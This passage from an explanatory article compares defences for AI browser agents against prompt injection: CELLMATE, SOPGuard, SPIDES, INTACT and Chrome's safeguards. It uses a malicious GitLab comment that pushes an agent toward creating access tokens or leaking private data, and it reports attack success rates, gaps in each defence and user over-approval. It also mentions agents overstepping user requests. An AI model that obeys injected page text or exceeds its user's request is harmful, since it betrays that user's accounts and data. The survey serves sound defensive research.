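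The GitLab task comes from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for prompt injection against web agents. *WASP* criticises earlier tests for either using unrealistic attacks or giving the attacker too much power. It has 21 attacker goals on two sites, 12 of them on GitLab. When Meng and colleagues ran the benchmark, its attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. The attacks were too weak to test a defence properly, so the team wrote 12 scripts that carried out the GitLab attackers' goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent would. CELLMATE blocked all 12, including attempts to delete projects and create access tokens.

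The checks increased page-loading time by 7.25% to 15%, depending on the length of the sitemap. A sequence of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without CELLMATE and 16.0 seconds with a sitemap of 300 entries. An agent spends much longer than that waiting for its model to respond.

CELLMATE controls which actions an agent takes but not what it writes. If the policy allows comments on GitLab, a hijacked agent can post private information in one. Most of WASP's attacks on its other site, Reddit, work through the content of ordinary comments, so CELLMATE's evaluation left them out. CELLMATE also gives the agent no permissions if the user doesn't name a site. The agent can buy a coffee maker on Amazon when asked to, but it can't search the whole web for the best one, although finding unfamiliar shops is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

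### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

Wang and colleagues studied the data an agent carries between sites, which CELLMATE does not cover. When an imitation of a page from GitHub, another code-hosting site, contained malicious instructions, Atlas copied private data from an earlier site into the page in 12 of 30 runs. On saved copies of real GitHub pages, the open-source browser BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 did so in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on where the data came from. No data leaked when the team removed the instructions and agents visited the two sites in turn.

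The team's defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent summarises or combines information, the new text inherits the labels of its sources. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify which sources the agent used for new text, then labels the text with their origins. Attaching every origin from the session would be simpler but would cause many false alarms. In tests with up to ten origins, the labels chosen by GPT-5.4 and o3 had an average overlap of at least 95.5% with people's labels. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

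With SOPGuard added, BrowserOS made no unauthorised transfers in the main tests. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. However, attackers who tried to confuse the labelling got a few transfers through. A transfer counts as authorised once the user clicks "Approve", even if the user didn't look closely.

SOPGuard has nothing to check in the GitLab example, because creating a token there moves no data from another site. It can also interrupt useful work. If the user asks the agent to copy an order number from a shop into a chat with a friend, SOPGuard will ask for approval even though the request was clear.

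### Tracking where information came from and where it may go

Zverev and colleagues argue that the boundary between origins is the wrong place for the main check. One site can hold both private messages and public comments, and many legitimate tasks require moving data between sites. Their system, SPIDES, uses information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that attaches rules to data and enforces them wherever the data goes.

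SPIDES labels each part of a page with whether it is trusted and who may read it. On a shop's page, the product name would be trusted and public, a customer's review would be untrusted and public, and only the user and the shop could read the user's saved card number. The site's operator puts these labels in the HTML, and the user keeps a list of operators they trust. SPIDES treats everything from sites whose operators aren't on the list as untrusted.

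SPIDES initially hides untrusted or private text from the agent's main model. It replaces each piece with a placeholder, such as "var_2", which the model can pass along without reading the original text. If the task requires a summary of the review, a separate model with no access to the browser can write one, which is also replaced with a placeholder. The main model can also request the hidden text, but SPIDES then checks its later actions more strictly.

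These checks follow two rules:

- A click, page visit or form submission on a trusted site could change something in the user's account. SPIDES allows it automatically only if no untrusted content has reached the main model or the command.
- Typing into a form without submitting it only sends data. SPIDES allows this if no untrusted content could have influenced it, or if the destination is on the list of permitted readers for all the private data involved.

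SPIDES asks the user to approve anything else, except commands that run arbitrary code, which it always blocks.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the test especially hard by letting the attacker control the model's actions once a malicious instruction reached it. Attacks succeeded 57% to 96% of the time with no defence, depending on the model, and 53% to 73% of the time with SOPGuard, but none succeeded with SPIDES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SOPGuard, because half the attacks aimed to cause unwanted actions and SOPGuard tries only to stop leaks.

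Two of the test cases show why origins can be a poor guide. In one, the agent had to check a speaker discount advertised on a deals site against the regular price on a shopping search engine, so it had to carry the product's name between the two sites. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed none in 21. In the other, a malicious message told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same social network. SOPGuard allowed this in every run and SPIDES in none.

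SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the completion rate fell from about 88% without a defence to 77%. With Claude Opus 5.5, it rose from 58% to 67%, because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the main model prevented some refusals. SPIDES also roughly doubled model costs, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task. It requested an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

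The team wrote the labels for its own test sites, but real operators would have to label millions of changing pages. A missing label is dangerous because SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. SPIDES also works only with agents that read the accessibility tree, so it would not protect one that relies on screenshots.

### Using what each page element can do

*What It Is, Not What It Says* describes a defence called INTACT, which relies on information the browser already has about what each page element can do, so it needs no help from site operators. A button can respond to a click and a text field can accept typing, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever instructions it contains.

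INTACT records what each element on the page can do and which company's script created or changed it. It then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short list of the actions chosen so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element. A malicious paragraph can therefore influence only the decision about that paragraph, and INTACT rejects any attempt to click it. INTACT also prompts the user for confirmation before acting on any element that comes from an outside company.

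In tests on 1,091 real pages, the researchers told the model to obey any malicious instruction it read. An ordinary planner, which sees the whole page, followed the attack 73.1% of the time. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks reached a step in the plan, and none could go further without the user's approval. In most of these cases, the attacker had added a form with a "Continue" button that looked like part of the task. INTACT never copied data from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's form.

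Planning this way took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. The researchers estimate that running more of the model's calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds. The extra cost was about a quarter of a cent per task.

An AI judge concluded that INTACT lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks. This figure probably understates the problem, because the judge could not decide about a third of the plans and nobody carried them out. INTACT also cannot compare values in different parts of a page, so it could not find the cheapest earbuds in a list.

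### One comment on GitLab, four sets of limits

Of the four systems, only CELLMATE has faced this GitLab task in a published test. The designs of the other three suggest how they would respond. The table assumes that GitLab has written the sitemap and labels that CELLMATE and SPIDES need:

| What happens | CELLMATE | SOPGuard | SPIDES | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts "we are working on it" | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
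| The stranger's comment asks for an access token | Refuses the request | Misses it | Hides the comment, or asks the user if the agent has read it | Refuses, because the comment can't control another element |
| The comment asks for text from the user's email | Refuses to open the email, but misses text the agent has already read | Asks the user | Hides the comment, or asks | Keeps the email out of the reply |
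| The comment asks for text from a private GitLab issue | Misses it | Misses it | Hides the comment, or asks | Keeps the text out of the reply |
| The comment contains a link to the stranger's site | Refuses to open the site | Misses it, but asks before the agent types other sites' data there | Hides the comment, or asks | May open the link, because GitLab delivered it |
| The user wants a reply that answers another person's question | Allows it | Allows it | Can do it, sometimes with approval | Can't do it, because the reply box is planned without the question |

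INTACT would be the most restrictive for someone who wants help with discussions, because writing a useful reply requires reading what other people wrote. CELLMATE and SOPGuard cover each other's gaps fairly well, but a browser with both would still not catch private GitLab text posted in a public comment.

### What Chrome does

Chrome's approach is less strict about individual actions but covers more kinds of threat. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several layers of defence from Google's security team.

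After Gemini picks an action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but not the page, so malicious text cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects the action, Gemini has to plan again or return control to the user. Meta's Sentinel has a similar role in Muse.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. Its design separates origins the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. A separate check, which is not exposed to untrusted page content, assigns origins to each set. Chrome does not show the model frames from unrelated origins, including many advertisements. The first release used a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because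 an attacker could hide stolen data in an address.

The agent asks for confirmation before it visits banking and medical sites on Google's list or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to stop before making a purchase, sending a message or taking another important action. Another model scans pages for prompt injection. The user can follow the agent's steps in a log and take over at any time.

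In the GitLab example, restricting origins wouldn't help, because the malicious comment and the token page are both on GitLab. The critic would probably flag creating a token as unrelated to the task, but it is a model and can make mistakes. *What It Is, Not What It Says* identifies another gap. Chrome treats text that an advertiser's script writes into the main page as the site's own. On the pages studied, the browser's usual method missed 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had created or changed.

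Google runs automated attacks on its own agent to find weaknesses, and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for reporting serious flaws. Zenity Labs still took over Gemini in Chrome in August 2026 despite these precautions.

### Who writes the rules

A limit on an agent also limits its user, so it matters who decides what the agent may do:

| System | Who writes the rules | What the user decides |
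|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE | The site operator, an employer or trusted volunteers | Whether to accept the policies chosen for a task |
| SOPGuard | The browser's developer | Whether to allow each transfer between origins |
| SPIDES | The site operator labels content; the browser's developer sets the rules for actions | Which sites to trust, and whether to allow exceptions |
| INTACT | The agent's developer, using web standards | Whether to act on outside companies' content |
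| Chrome | Google | Whether to approve sensitive steps |

Meng and colleagues expect operators to write good policies because they want to protect their customers. That is plausible for access tokens and payments, where the operator and the user want the same thing, but less so for cancelling a subscription. An operator could list cancellation as an action and offer no policy that allows it, which would make the security measure another obstacle to cancelling. Volunteers could write alternative policies, as EasyList's volunteers do for ad blockers, but they would have to keep up with every site redesign.

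SPIDES gives operators a different kind of influence, because it protects the user from strangers on a shop's site but not from the shop itself. A shop on the user's trusted list could label its own sponsored recommendations as trusted, and the main model would then read them like any other product information.

SOPGuard and INTACT give the operator little control. They give more to the company that supplies the browser or agent, which could approve its own services automatically or ask for confirmation more often on a rival's site. Open-source code would make such favouritism easier to find.

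Users could also write their own rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

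The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. Their blocking rate for unwanted actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who judged every action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. Yan's three groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show exactly why the rule-writers approved more, but it suggests that letting users write the rules gives them little extra control if they mostly choose to decide later.

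### When people approve too much

Most of these systems ask the user to confirm the hardest decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems ask for approval while the agent works, even though this demands more mental effort from users than other methods. People tire of the requests and start to approve them without much thought.

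Some users turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files on a computer. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do contributed to 31 reports, some of them among those 80. Browser agents probably ask for approval less often than coding agents, but a prompt such as "Allow click on ref_32?" would be just as uninformative.

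The test results for SPIDES assume an ideal user who refuses every harmful request. In Yan's study, even people who judged each action let roughly 40% of the unwanted ones through. If users approved the same share of the harmful requests that reached them through INTACT, about 5% of the attacks in its test would succeed, compared with none for an ideal user and 73% for the ordinary planner. Yan's participants had no money at stake, though, and might have been more careful with their own accounts.

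Users might consider each question more carefully if they were asked less often. With INTACT, they would have faced no questions in 979 of its 1,091 ordinary tasks. About half of the remaining 112 involved cookie notices, which a browser could handle with a standing preference. CELLMATE's main question comes before the task begins, when the user still remembers what they asked for and no page could have influenced the agent.

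The content of an approval request matters too. Users can judge "Send text from your email to GitLab?" more easily than a request to type into a box, especially if the prompt shows the text. A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, including one that links the agent's request to its earlier actions and their combined effect.

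For payments, Chrome sometimes asks the user to complete the final step instead of asking for approval to let the agent do it. When the user presses the shop's own order button, they can see the basket, the total and the delivery address on the real page. This makes a careless approval less likely, but the agent can't finish the purchase while the user is away.
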